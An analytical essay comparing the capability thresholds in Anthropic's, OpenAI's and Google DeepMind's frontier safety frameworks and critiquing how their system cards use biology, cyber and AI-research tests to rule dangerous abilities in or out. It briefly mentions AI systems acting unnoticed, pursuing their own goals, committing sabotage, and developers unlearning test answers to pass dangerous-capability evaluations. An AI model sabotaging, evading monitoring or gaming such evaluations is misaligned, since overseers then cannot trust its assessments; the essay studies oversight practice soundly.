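Google DeepMind had no upper biology level in version 3.0. Its next revision added a lower level, called a Tracked Capability Level, for "significant" risks, while its Critical Capability Levels cover "severe" ones. The company assesses the remaining risk at both levels, but only a model at a critical level also needs a safety case, which is a structured argument that the risk is acceptable. The company's 2025 verdicts that a model was below CBRN uplift level 1 therefore don't show whether it would have reached the new tracked level.

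The companies' thresholds cover different weapons. Google DeepMind's level includes radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI researches the risk from those weapons but has no threshold for it, and Anthropic's current thresholds cover only chemical and biological weapons.

### Ability and expected harm

A model can reach OpenAI's High level for cyber without reaching Google DeepMind's level, because OpenAI's depends only on the model's ability, while Google DeepMind's requires "additional expected harm at severe scale".

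Expected harm is the average harm across possible outcomes, weighted by their probability. For one kind of attack, it equals the number of attempts per year, times the chance that an attempt succeeds, times the damage from each success. The harm a model adds is the total expected harm with the model minus the total without it.

Suppose a model can carry out an entire attack on an ordinary, reasonably well-defended company. It meets OpenAI's High threshold, which covers that ability. Suppose also that criminals make 10,000 such attempts a year without the model, of which 2% succeed, and 15,000 with it, of which 3% succeed. The model then raises the number of successful attacks from 200 to 450 a year, an increase of 250.

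If each attack costs the victim $200,000, the model adds $50 million of harm a year. If each costs $4 million, it adds $1 billion. Google DeepMind gives no figure for "severe scale", but if it meant $1 billion a year, the model would meet the threshold only in the second case. The model's abilities are the same in both cases, but the damage from each attack differs, and that depends partly on things like whether the victims kept good backups.

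Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* defines critical levels by the risk a model may pose "absent mitigation measures", so restricting who can use a model shouldn't keep it below a harm threshold. Restrictions matter at a later step, when the company decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

Conversely, a model could add severe harm without automating a whole attack, for example by making skilled teams much better at attacking hospitals while people still carry out most of the steps. OpenAI's definition of High mentions automation only as an example of removing a bottleneck, so the company might classify this model as High too, but the wording leaves this unclear.

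OpenAI also starts from harm, so the two approaches differ less than they seem to. It counts harm as severe if thousands of people die or are gravely injured, or if the economic cost reaches hundreds of billions of dollars, and it chooses abilities that would meaningfully raise the risk of such harm. OpenAI considers the harm when it writes the threshold, and afterwards only has to check whether a model has the ability. Under Google DeepMind's wording, the company has to consider the harm again for each model.

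A threshold on ability can go out of date. If companies became much better at defending themselves, OpenAI would still have to rate a model High for an ability that now did little damage. A harm threshold adjusts automatically, at least in principle, but it depends on estimates of harm, which are poor. Anterola and colleagues, who propose common thresholds for the industry, cite an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. The losses reported to the FBI in 2024 came to $16.6 billion. Two careful people could easily disagree about whether a model had added $1 billion to a total this uncertain, but they would find it easier to agree on whether it had completed an attack in a test.

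In biology, the same researchers found the evidence too limited to support any figure, which is a problem for a biology threshold that depends on added harm.

For these reasons, an ability threshold seems better for classifications that outsiders are supposed to check, provided the developer revisits the threshold as circumstances change. Harm estimates are more useful for deciding which abilities should have a threshold.

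Anthropic still has neither kind of cyber threshold, because none of the four revisions to its policy since February 2026 restored the category. Anthropic says it keeps the policy focused on the catastrophic risks it prioritises most, which may explain the omission. However, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), Anthropic's Mythos system identified thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities across nearly every major operating system and browser.

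### Automated AI research

Thresholds for AI research don't divide neatly into the same four parts, because the people getting help are the developer's own staff and the harm is indirect. These thresholds mainly concern how much a model speeds up research.

A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold if its effect is equivalent to giving each OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. It reaches Critical if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if it produces a generation's worth of improvement, such as the step from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024 (for example, four weeks). That pace must be sustainable for several months.

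Anthropic also has two criteria, but meeting either one reaches the same threshold. The first is that its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five. The second is that AI progress has doubled in speed, automation has plausibly caused much of the increase, and even greater acceleration is likely to follow.

In Anthropic's example of the doubling, developers in a normal year use 3 times as much computing power and their algorithms become 3 times as efficient, which increases effective scale 9-fold. Doubling the rate of progress would fit two such years into one. Because the gains multiply, effective scale would then increase 9 × 9 = 81-fold in a year.

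OpenAI's second route requires progress at five times the pace of 2024, whereas Anthropic's requires only double its baseline. OpenAI's baseline is a single year, while Anthropic's includes the fastest progress it has seen over at least three model generations without much help from AI. If both measured progress in the same way, a company whose progress had tripled because of automation could cross Anthropic's threshold and still be well short of OpenAI's. Even so, the difference would matter a great deal, because OpenAI's framework requires it to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards.

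Google DeepMind also has critical levels for AI research, which it uses to identify when a model's research ability could "reduce society's overall ability to manage AI risks". It may use its own success in speeding up research as evidence, because it doesn't expect other groups to put much more effort into this than it does. Version 3.1 also added a tracked level in this area for stealth and situational awareness, roughly a model's ability to act unnoticed and to understand its own circumstances.

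Anthropic has had the most trouble wording its thresholds. In March 2025 it split its AI-research threshold into two levels. The lower was the ability to fully automate entry-level research, and the upper was the ability to speed up progress dramatically. Anthropic found the lower level hard to rule out for Claude Opus 4.6. Two weeks after admitting this, it published version 3.0 of its policy, which no longer had that level. The new threshold was the ability to compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year.

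The timing looks bad, although Anthropic did not simply drop the safeguards attached to the old level. If a model had crossed that level, Anthropic would have had to explain how it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing goals of its own. Version 3.0 covers that risk under a separate heading, for AI systems in a position to commit serious sabotage, which can apply well before research is fully automated. But version 3.0 no longer has a threshold for whether models can do the work of a junior researcher.

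Anthropic later clarified the new wording too. Readers pointed out that doubling "the rate of progress" could mean doubling researchers' productivity, which is much easier, so in April Anthropic specified that it meant progress in AI abilities overall. In July it addressed another ambiguity. Suppose that AI progress would have fallen to half its usual pace without AI tools, and that the tools bring it back to normal. Progress is then twice as fast as it would have been without the tools, but no faster than usual. Anthropic decided that this would not cross the threshold, because the trend might well continue without accelerating.

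That is a reasonable choice if the aim is to detect runaway improvement, but it also means a model could do half of the world's AI research without crossing the threshold, so long as progress had become harder at the same rate. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report covers the period to 15 July, a week after the July wording took effect.

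### How measurable the thresholds are

Stelling and colleagues graded the frameworks against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. In the March 2026 version of their study, scores on 65 weighted criteria ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that combined the best practices from all twelve frameworks would score 51%.

The breakdown of scores suggests that companies could not fix their thresholds by copying one another. On risk analysis and evaluation, the category that covers thresholds, the combined best practices score only 28%, against a median of 17%, so a company with vague thresholds has very few good examples to copy. A company with weak oversight has better examples, because the combined best practices on governance score 75%, against a median of 20%.

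The study scored all twelve companies below 25% on defining a risk tolerance. A risk tolerance is the most risk a company will accept, stated as a probability and a severity of harm. A hypothetical example is a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of contributing to 1,000 deaths. OpenAI's definition of severe harm gives a severity but no probability. Many companies give neither, and use words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without tying them to anything measurable.

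In the study's scheme, the company next turns its tolerance into pairs of indicators. Each pair has a key risk indicator, such as a test score, and a measure of how well the safeguards work. If the model reaches the first, the safeguards must reach the second, and the company should pause if they can't. It should also use a risk model to show that each pair keeps the risk within the company's tolerance, and leave a margin for abilities that appear unexpectedly.

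None of the capability thresholds above includes a test score. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that OpenAI's document contains no details of its capability tests. Google DeepMind's alert thresholds are closer to key risk indicators, but the company may base them partly on expert opinion and may adjust them as models improve.

The researchers graded whether a commitment was present, not how good it was, and acknowledge that they had to use judgement. Their standard is also demanding for a field this young. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both published new versions since March, but the revisions described above made some thresholds more specific without adding test scores, so they would not obviously change the finding on measurable thresholds.

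The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, came to a similar view in summer 2026. Its panel of seven experts graded nine companies, using evidence up to 3 June. The institute reported that the leading companies had published fuller frameworks, but that these "sometimes lack quantitative thresholds". It recommended that Anthropic replace its qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones, and that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta make their thresholds measurable.

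### The case for vague wording

Developers can reply that precise wording would be premature. Anthropic says it cannot yet give "highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. In October 2024, when it stopped specifying tests in advance, it argued that fixed tests might miss new risks or be too cautious, and that its most accurate tests changed often. Google DeepMind expects "some level of subjective analysis" while the science develops. Stelling and colleagues accept that allowing discretion may be pragmatic.

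Anthropic's first year with a policy supports this argument. The original policy included a safety margin equivalent to a sixfold increase in scale, but Anthropic found that it could not predict abilities that far ahead with its methods. It also replaced some placeholder tests of autonomy with ones it considered better, though on one reading of the policy it should have revised the text first. Precise rules would have done more harm than good here if they had forced the company to keep running poor tests.

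However, this argument applies only to tests, and the thresholds are vague in other ways. A company can say who gets the help, what the baseline is and how much harm it has in mind without specifying a test. For example, it can write "thousands of deaths" without any progress in the science of evaluation. Anthropic made CB-2 much more specific in May 2026, while still saying that it could not specify the tests.

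The AI-research threshold is a harder case because it is among the most precise and yet has needed repeated correction. Anthropic admits that it "has proven difficult to operationalize". But readers could point out that "the rate of progress" had two meanings only because the company had committed to a particular multiple of that rate. If the policy had said only "dramatically accelerate", the same ambiguity would have existed, but readers would have had little reason to raise it.

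Another defence of vague thresholds is that companies shouldn't make promises they may not keep. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* concludes that, on balance, honesty about constraints is better than commitments that a company won't follow. This seems right, but it doesn't require vague thresholds, because a company can describe an ability exactly and still admit that it might not pause if its model gains that ability. Anthropic now does something like this by separating its own plans from what it recommends for the whole industry.

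Companies also have a legal incentive to keep their frameworks vague. California can fine large developers up to $1 million for each violation of their own frameworks, although Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. A vague framework is harder to violate, so companies would have this incentive no matter how much the science improved.

The drawback of precise thresholds is that companies would have to revise them often, and a company might be tempted to do so just as a model was about to cross one. Public records of each change make this easier to notice. Anthropic lists its revisions with dates and reasons, so outsiders can see that it dropped the lower AI-research level two weeks after reporting difficulty in ruling it out. Google DeepMind publicized its latest change less. Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* notes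 that version 3.1 was the first without a press release, and Google DeepMind (2025) announced the new tracked levels in a note added to its post about the previous version.

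## What result would have changed the verdict: rule-in and rule-out criteria

A developer could state in its system card what score on each test would have led to a different risk level. The frameworks leave these numbers out, but a developer writing a system card already knows which tests it ran. In 2025 Anthropic published such cut-offs for most of its biology tests. Ho and Berg found no clear ones for any biology test by OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Meta.

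A rule-out criterion works only if almost every model with the dangerous ability scores above the test's cut-off, while a rule-in criterion works only if almost no model without the ability scores above it.

### Why a test can rule an ability out but not in

Alder's and Birch's models both scored 60% on Bench Repair, an invented test. Suppose that 98% of models that could guide an amateur through the whole job would score above 50%, and that half of the models that couldn't would too, because finding a mistake on paper is easier than talking someone through the work.

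If a model is initially thought to have an even chance of having the ability, a score below 50% lowers that chance to 0.02 ÷ (0.02 + 0.50), or about 4%, which nearly settles the question. A score above 50% raises it to only 0.98 ÷ (0.98 + 0.50), or about 66%, which leaves the question open.

A trial with amateurs in a real laboratory could instead be better at ruling danger in than at ruling it out. Suppose that amateurs would complete the task with 40% of dangerous models (with the rest, they would run out of time or give up), but with only 1% of harmless models. If the chance that a model is dangerous was 50% before the trial, success would raise it to about 98%, but failure would only lower it to about 38%.

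Anthropic drew the same distinction when it reported on Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4. Most of its tests were meant to rule abilities out. Tests meant to rule them in set a higher bar and are harder to run, because they typically involve uplift trials. Three months earlier, the *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card* had explained why Anthropic's AI research tasks could only rule an ability out. A model that fails most of them probably can't speed up research much, but a model that passes them may not be able to either.

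When a model passes a rule-out test, the developer mostly learns that it needs a harder test, and learns little about whether the model is dangerous.

### The argument behind "below the threshold"

A developer that uses a test to place a model below a threshold relies on this argument:

1. The dangerous ability requires a skill, S.
2. Test T measures S, and a model with enough of S would score at least C.
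3. The developer tested the model at its best.
4. The model scored below C.
5. Therefore the model lacks the dangerous ability.

The score establishes only the fourth line. If any of the first three is false, the model could be dangerous even though the developer reported its score accurately.

The ability requires the skill only if there is no way around it. In their cyber risk model, Anterola and colleagues multiply the chances of success at each stage when every stage of an attack has to succeed. With two stages at 90% and one at 5%, the whole attack succeeds about 4% of the time, so a test of the weak stage is enough to rule it out. But if there are two independent ways to get through a stage, with chances *p* and *q*, the attacker's chance of getting through is 1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*). If these chances are 5% and 60%, the attacker gets through 62% of the time, and testing only the first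 way would be badly misleading.

It's also hard to show that a test measures the right skill. Anthropic has argued that quiz performance isn't enough, and that developers need to test what people can do with a model against what they could do with the internet. Yet according to the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), Anthropic was the only one of seven developers to report such a trial by July 2025.

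On testing a model at its best, the Future of Life Institute's *Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) notes that Anthropic and OpenAI both tested versions without safeguards, but neither reported training a version specifically for the dangerous task. It found no mention of Google DeepMind doing either.

An outsider can follow nearly all of Anthropic's reasoning in one of its tests of Opus 4. The test was a set of self-contained AI research tasks, and Anthropic had committed in advance to treating a score below 0.6 as ruling out the ability to do an entry-level researcher's job. Opus 4 scored 0.355 and Sonnet 4 scored 0.365, both lower than the older Sonnet 3.7, which scored 0.440. Anthropic was still investigating why, but noted that it had designed the prompts and settings mainly for Sonnet 3.7, which gave it some reason to doubt that it had tested the new models at their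 best.

Opus 4 would have needed another 0.245 to reach the 0.6 cut-off, nearly three times the gap between it and Sonnet 3.7. Better prompts would probably not have raised its score that much, so the conclusion looks safe. Nobody outside the company could have made this calculation without knowing the cut-off.

A staff survey in the same set of tests is harder to check. Anthropic would count it as ruling the ability out if fewer than half of the participants thought the model could fully replace a junior researcher and their median estimate of the productivity gain was below threefold. None of the four participants thought Opus 4 could replace a junior researcher, but Anthropic's survey results don't include the median estimate.

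### What the 2025 reports left unstated

In *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, Stein-Perlman mainly objects that developers reported results, many of which looked strong, and then concluded that the model was safe without explaining how the results supported that conclusion. The table applies the argument above to the reports he criticised.

| Developer and field | What it reported | What it left unstated |
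|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, biology | Four tests, three with expert scores | How scores translate into help for novices; the cut-off |
| OpenAI, cyber | Success rates on challenges; two simulated networks | The cut-off for the challenges |
| Google DeepMind, biology | Six multiple-choice tests; a summary of open-ended probing | Why the scores imply safety; the cut-off; expert scores |
| Google DeepMind, cyber | Challenges solved | The cut-off |
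| Anthropic, biology | Ten evaluations, most with cut-offs | What the cut-offs mean; which tests decide the verdict |
| Anthropic, cyber | Challenges solved; a vague comparison on simulated networks | The cut-off; the scores on the simulated networks |

OpenAI wrote that o3 was on the cusp of helping novices in biology. Stein-Perlman objects that OpenAI didn't explain how it reached this conclusion or what results would have changed it. He thinks the results, if anything, suggest the model is dangerous. OpenAI described one of the four tests as close to saturation, and by his reading the models matched or beat experts on the other three.

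In OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card*, every version fell short of the experts' consensus score on two of the tests, but OpenAI doesn't say that this score was the cut-off. The cut-off can't have been the average expert's score on the virology test, because GPT-4o, a much older model, had beaten that.

Later that summer, OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as High in biology, although it wrote in its report *ChatGPT agent* that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. OpenAI had never said what result would move a model up to High, so readers couldn't tell whether the new verdict came from a test result or a change in attitude.

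OpenAI gave two reasons for placing o3 and o4-mini below High in cyber. The models could not "sufficiently succeed" at professional-level capture-the-flag challenges, which are hacking exercises. They also could not complete an attack on a simulated network unless OpenAI gave them part of the solution.

Stein-Perlman points out that Deep Research, an earlier OpenAI system, had solved 70% of the professional-level challenges without using the internet, and that OpenAI never said what score would indicate danger. With twelve attempts at each challenge, o3 solved 59% and o4-mini 41%. If OpenAI held all three systems to the same cut-off, that cut-off must have been above 70%. OpenAI wrote that it compares these scores with the thresholds in its Preparedness Framework, but the framework contains no test scores.

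The simulated networks come closer to a proper criterion. OpenAI concluded that neither model posed a high risk of autonomous attack because neither had solved either of two scenarios, even with hints. Solving one could therefore have changed the verdict, but OpenAI considered one scenario much easier and less realistic than the other, and it didn't say whether solving only that one would have been enough.

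For Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google DeepMind reported results from six multiple-choice biology tests without human scores or cut-offs. Stein-Perlman couldn't tell whether the company thought the model was weaker than a human expert, or that it was safe even if it was stronger. The distinction matters because the expert scores that Reed and colleagues later added to the chart of results would refute the first claim, at least on three of the tests, but would not affect the second.

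Google DeepMind also relied on open-ended probing, and concluded that the model did not "consistently or completely" get people through the key stages. Although this would justify saying that the company had not ruled the ability in, it is a poor reason for ruling it out, because a model that got half of its users through those stages would not do so consistently either.

Stein-Perlman accepts that Gemini 2.5 Pro's cyber scores were low enough to suggest that the model lacked the ability, but Google DeepMind again gave no cut-off. The company kept its verdict for the next model, Gemini 3 Pro, although it solved 11 of the 12 hardest problems in one benchmark. That verdict may well have been right, but readers of the Gemini 2.5 Pro report could not have known whether that score would count as dangerous.

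Anthropic published many cut-offs for biology but mostly did not explain what they meant or which tests the verdict depended on. Stein-Perlman also objects to Anthropic's repeated observation that Sonnet 4 was less capable than Opus 4, because a model can be less capable than a dangerous model and still be dangerous.

For example, Anthropic set both rule-in and rule-out thresholds for the long virology tasks, but they didn't determine the verdict for either Sonnet 4 or Opus 4. Sonnet 4 scored between the two thresholds on both tasks. Anthropic had set out to rule the ability out for this model, but it commented that Sonnet 4 remained below the rule-in threshold, which was true but didn't show that the ability was absent. Opus 4 crossed the rule-in threshold on one of the tasks, and Anthropic concluded only that it couldn't rule the ability out.

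Stein-Perlman calls two of Anthropic's biology thresholds absurd. One is for the uplift trial, and the other requires a model to match or beat experts on at least 27 of 33 questions about biological weapons. Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 each beat the experts on 17, which Anthropic described as well below the threshold of concern.

Ignoring ties, a model exactly as good as the experts would beat them on about half of the questions, or 16 or 17 out of 33. It would reach 27 by luck less than once in 6,000 tries. The cut-off therefore requires a model that knows a good deal more than the experts, although the danger in question is an amateur getting useful help. This might be a reasonable rule-in criterion, but a score below it can't rule much out. Anthropic could reply that written answers overstate how much a model helps in practice, so the bar should be high. It would then need to say how large an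 allowance it was making, and why. (It did warn that the marking of this test was unreliable.)

Anthropic gave no cut-offs for cyber. It named two groups of tests as its key indicators of catastrophic risk, a set of network challenges and a set of larger simulated networks. Opus 4 solved two of the four network challenges. Anthropic wrote only that Opus 4 generally did better on the larger networks than Sonnet 3.7, which, according to Stein-Perlman, had already passed two of the three. Anthropic didn't test Sonnet 4 on these. It concluded that neither model showed catastrophically risky abilities. That may have been correct, but readers could not derive it from the results.

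### A threshold of 125%

The other threshold that Stein-Perlman calls absurd is the one for Anthropic's uplift trial. Anthropic judged that an uplift of five times or more would create significant additional risk. The control group, which had no model, averaged 25%, so Ho and Berg asked whether participants with the model would have to average 125% to reach the threshold.

That could make sense if scores can exceed 100%, but Anthropic didn't publish the range of possible scores. If 100% is the maximum, the largest possible uplift is fourfold, and the model would fall short of the threshold even if every participant using it wrote a perfect plan.

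Anthropic also expressed the threshold as a "raw uplift" of 0.8. If that means the difference between the two groups' scores, the group with the model would have to score 105%, which is also impossible. Ho and Berg suggest that Anthropic may have divided the difference by the score of the group with the model. That gives (125 − 25) ÷ 125 = 0.8, which is the fivefold threshold in another form.

The Claude 3.7 Sonnet card suggests where the problem came from. Anthropic had worked out the fivefold figure for a "real-world" trial, then adopted a similar threshold for written plans to be cautious. In the real world, an amateur's chance of success without a model might be tiny, so a model could easily multiply it by five, for example from 1% to 5%. But a written plan can earn marks for the parts that are right. The control group had already earned a quarter of the marks, so even a perfect score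 would have been only a fourfold increase, and the threshold was impossible to reach.

The lower threshold, an uplift of 2.8 times, doesn't have this problem. Because the control group averaged 25%, the group using Opus 4 needed to average 70% to reach it, and averaged 63%. If the control group had averaged 22%, the same 63% would have been an uplift of 2.9 times, above the threshold. With groups this small, a three-point difference could easily be chance.

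Anthropic used a better rule-in criterion in February 2025. Before its trials of Sonnet 3.7, it specified that an average score of 80% in the group with the model would indicate the dangerous ability. In the two trials it reported, the groups with the model averaged 50% and 57%. A fixed score is easy to understand and can be reached whatever the control group scores. However, the Claude 4 card's section on the trial gives only the multiples.

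The marking changed between the two cards as well. Anthropic first reported an uplift of about 2.1 times for Sonnet 3.7, then 1.53 under an updated version of Deloitte's marking scheme, but the limit stayed at 2.8. If the new scheme caused the whole drop and reduced every model's uplift in proportion, an equally strict limit would have been about 2.0, and Opus 4's 2.53 would have been well over it. This calculation is rough because other things may have changed between the trials. But a developer that changes how it marks a test should also explain why the old limit still applies.

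### A saturated test used again

In February 2025, Anthropic reported Sonnet 3.7's results on four parts of LAB-Bench, the set of laboratory biology tests. It wrote that the benchmark was saturated for the purpose of assigning a safety level, so it no longer considered LAB-Bench "a valid rule-out evaluation". In May, it reported results on the same four parts for Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, with the same cut-off. Stein-Perlman noticed that Anthropic did not repeat or mention its earlier warning.

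A charitable explanation is that the test had not yet stopped working under the cut-off, which requires a model to reach human level on all four parts. Anthropic found that Opus 4 did so on three but fell well short on interpreting figures. But in that case, the company should have withdrawn its February statement. The rule is also doubtful, because requiring all four makes sense for ruling out risk only if an amateur needs the model's help with every part. Someone who can look at a figure and describe it to the model could presumably manage that part without help.

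Elsewhere in the same card, Anthropic did what Stein-Perlman wanted. It had decided that it could rule out a certain level of programming ability only if a model succeeded in fewer than 20% of its attempts at a data-cleaning task. Opus 4 succeeded in 15 of 46 attempts and Sonnet 4 in 8 of 29. Anthropic reported that both had crossed the threshold and that the test could no longer be used to rule the ability out.

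Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, from autumn 2025, again lists LAB-Bench among its biology tests. It does not list the two tests with the disputed thresholds, which are the uplift trial and the 33 questions about biological weapons.

Anthropic uses the word "saturated" more broadly than most people, which causes part of the confusion. It called the Virology Capabilities Test saturated because even Sonnet 3.7 had beaten the experts' average. Ho and Berg thought this was probably a mistake, because the best score at the time was only 43.8%. Both have a point, because once models beat the experts, Anthropic could no longer use that cut-off to rule the ability out, but the test could still show which of two models was better. It still did in 2026, when Claude Mythos Preview scored 57.4% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 48.3%, according to *Section 2*, a set of notes on the Mythos Preview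 system card.

### Reasons for not publishing cut-offs

Many cut-offs quickly become obsolete. For example, SecureBio has reported that a pre-release model outscored all of the human experts on the Virology Capabilities Test, so a cut-off at the experts' average can no longer rule anything out for the best models. This is a good reason not to fix cut-offs in a policy for several years, but a poor reason to leave them out of a system card, because a developer issues a new card with each release and can choose new tests and cut-offs every time. Readers also learn from an obsolete cut-off that the developer has lost one of its reasons for thinking a model safe.

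Another worry is that developers would train their models to the test. A developer tempted to seek a low score on a test of dangerous abilities could remove only the knowledge that the test covers. For example, Ho and Berg note that the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a set of questions about hazardous knowledge, exists partly to help researchers make models "unlearn" such information. A model could unlearn the answers to those questions and keep much of the related knowledge.

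However, a developer already knows its own cut-offs, so publishing them gives it no new way to cheat. Cheating is a more serious worry if a regulator sets the cut-off or if the test questions are public. The obvious solution to the second problem is to keep the questions private and publish the cut-off.

Publishing details could also help people who want to do harm. Anthropic withholds some of its biology cut-offs and results for this reason, although it shares the complete assessment with its outside testers. Ho and Berg accept part of this concern, but point out that developers also omit harmless details, such as the range of possible scores in the uplift trial. The test questions and a detailed list of a model's mistakes could be dangerous. It's hard to see how anyone could misuse the knowledge that a score of 80% would have worried a developer, and Anthropic has published that figure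 anyway. The risk of misuse is therefore a reason to withhold the contents of tests, and perhaps a few unusually revealing results, but not cut-offs in general.

The objection that no cut-off can replace expert judgement is much stronger. If Anthropic had applied ASL-3 protections whenever any biology test failed to rule the ability out, Sonnet 3.7 would already have needed them, because it scored 69.7% on a long virology task, between the two cut-offs. If Anthropic had required a model to reach the cut-off on every test before applying them, even Opus 4 would not have needed them, because it beat the experts on only 17 of the 33 questions. Neither rule seems sensible, so somebody has to weigh the results.

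Judgement also matters when a test is flawed. On two of six computational biology tasks, many of the models' answers scored above the lower cut-off that Anthropic's partners had set. Anthropic found that on some of the tasks, models could score very highly by searching the literature or remembering published work, rather than by doing the new analysis it wanted to test. A mechanical rule would have missed this flaw, but an explanation found after an unwelcome result is hard to tell from an excuse unless the developer said beforehand what it would discount.

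So developers need judgement, but they can still say what would have changed their verdict. Anthropic could have written, for instance, that it would have treated Sonnet 4 like Opus 4 if the uplift group had averaged 60%, or if Deloitte's experts had found the two models equally capable. The criterion needn't be a number. Anthropic set no score for the conversations between Deloitte's experts and the models, but it asked a definite question, whether releasing the model without ASL-3 protections would meaningfully increase the risk of harm. Stein-Perlman asks developers to explain how they interpret their results and what would change their minds, which he thinks "should be easy", and the STREAM proposal contains a similar request. None of the four objections gives developers a good reason to refuse such requests.

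### From named tests to general arguments

Anthropic stopped naming tests in its policy in October 2024, which left its system cards as the main place to find them. The *Claude Sonnet 4.6 System Card* (February 2026) still lists individual tests for AI research and cyber, but it has no separate entry for the research tasks with the 0.6 cut-off or for the staff survey. In cyber, it has no entry for the larger simulated networks, which Anthropic had named among its key indicators nine months earlier.

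Some cut-offs were still in use in the spring. *Section 2* gives a benchmark of 0.80 for one of Anthropic's biology tests of Claude Mythos Preview. It also describes a new virology uplift trial, in which the control group averaged 0.27 and the group with Mythos Preview averaged 0.68. That 2.5-fold uplift is almost exactly what Anthropic had measured for Opus 4, but the trials were different, so the similar figures don't show that the newer model was no more helpful. In fact, people using Mythos Preview made 4.3 critical errors on average, against 6.6 with Opus 4.6. If Anthropic had applied its old limits to this trial, Mythos Preview would have stayed below the 2.8-fold limit, and reaching the fivefold limit would have required an average score of 135%.

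The long virology tasks also leave little room for higher scores. *Section 2* gives scores between 0.79 and 1.00 for the models that Anthropic compared, which are close to or above the old rule-in threshold of 80%. Tests like these can no longer support a claim that a leading model can't help amateurs. A developer that wants to place its model below a threshold has to find harder tests or rely on other kinds of evidence.

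For automated AI research, Anthropic increasingly does the latter. It now makes its case in a Risk Report, which can include evidence that a fixed test would miss, such as how much its own staff get done with the model. This is a sensible response to tests that no longer work, and it could be more convincing than a score on a few programming tasks. But it's harder to check, because a general argument needn't contain a figure that a later result could contradict. Anthropic could fix this by stating which observations would show the argument to be wrong, as it once did with the score of 0.6.

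Outsiders with enough access can examine such an argument in other ways. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* covers Anthropic's Risk Report of February 2026. For this review, METR had material that ordinary readers don't have: five passages missing from the report's public version, a draft of an internal review, and Anthropic's answers to more than two dozen questions.

This difficulty extends beyond Anthropic. In July 2026, Anterola and colleagues wrote that frontier AI companies often rely on internal, proprietary tests, which makes it hard for others to verify whether a model has crossed a threshold. The researchers want to use scores on tests such as UK AISI's simulated network to estimate how often real attacks would succeed, and then how much harm to expect, so that a given score would have a known consequence. For now, many of the numbers in that calculation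 are illustrative values they chose themselves.

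## What the test scores can and cannot show

Developers can estimate harm from test scores only if a score means roughly the same thing whenever a developer reports it, and at present it often doesn't. Different testers can get very different scores from the same model, so a difference between two models' scores may not reflect a difference in ability.

Two models can get the same score without being equally dangerous. The test may be too easy to show that one of them is better, or it may measure a skill attackers already have. One developer may also publish its model's weights while the other keeps its model behind filters. The first model is then much easier for attackers to misuse, but a test of ability doesn't measure that difference.

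### What the biology tests measured in 2025

Ho and Berg reviewed eight developers in June 2025 and found that the most common kind of biology test was the benchmark, a set of closed questions marked automatically. Benchmarks made up about 40% of the tests at Anthropic (four of ten), 50% at OpenAI (two of four) and 80% at Google DeepMind (four of five). These percentages are based on very few tests, and Ho and Berg apparently counted all the parts of LAB-Bench as one. Google DeepMind and Anthropic ran the same number of benchmarks, but Google DeepMind's share was higher because it ran only one other test, while Anthropic ran six others.

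Benchmarks are the only tests whose results are easy to compare over time and between companies, and outsiders can usually read some of the questions. But the questions vary a lot in quality. Ho and Berg thought the Virology Capabilities Test much more informative than the other two common benchmarks, LAB-Bench and the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, because it asks about practical problems that virologists rarely write down. One part of LAB-Bench asks models to find errors that its makers inserted into published laboratory procedures, but a real attacker could look up the correct procedure. They thought many questions in the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy were closer to a science quiz.

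Most of these benchmarks had also become saturated. In early 2023, models mostly scored below human experts on the public biology benchmarks. By mid-2025, they clearly outscored the experts on most of them and were approaching full marks. Of the three common benchmarks, only the Virology Capabilities Test was not saturated.

Outsiders knew much less about the tests that weren't benchmarks. Anthropic did not publish the marking scheme for its uplift trial, and OpenAI did not say whether the people who probed o3's biology safeguards were experts. Ho and Berg could do little more than trust the results the companies reported. They also pointed out that a company has an incentive to test less thoroughly, since a worrying result means more safeguards and more delay. Outside testers don't have this incentive, but they published results less often and sometimes left out the names of the models.

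Like Anthropic, Ho and Berg concluded that low scores are reassuring but high scores are highly ambiguous, because benchmarks almost always leave out complications of real work. For example, sceptics emphasise that laboratory work takes hands-on skill that people learn by doing, and equipment that is expensive and hard to buy unnoticed. The tests of the time barely covered either obstacle. Ho and Berg thought that sceptics somewhat overstated the importance of hands-on skill, since virologists don't seem to rank it far above the other obstacles. They also noted that quite a lot of people already have access to a laboratory.

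They thought the tests as a whole made it plausible that AI could enable amateurs to make biological weapons, but gave no strong evidence that it could. This plausibility was enough for them to call Anthropic "largely justified" in applying its ASL-3 protections to Claude Opus 4.

### Where AI Lab Watch disagrees

Stein-Perlman criticized the companies much more harshly in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*. He objected to the missing explanations, and also to bad testing that led the companies to underestimate their models. Ho and Berg saw ambiguous results, but he thought o3's biology scores looked like evidence of danger.

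The two reviews are closer than they sound, because neither accepts that the published scores had ruled out the danger. They differ more about the remedy. If Ho and Berg are right, developers who honestly gave the explanation Stein-Perlman asks for would often have to admit that nobody knows what a high score means, and they would need harder tests to say more.

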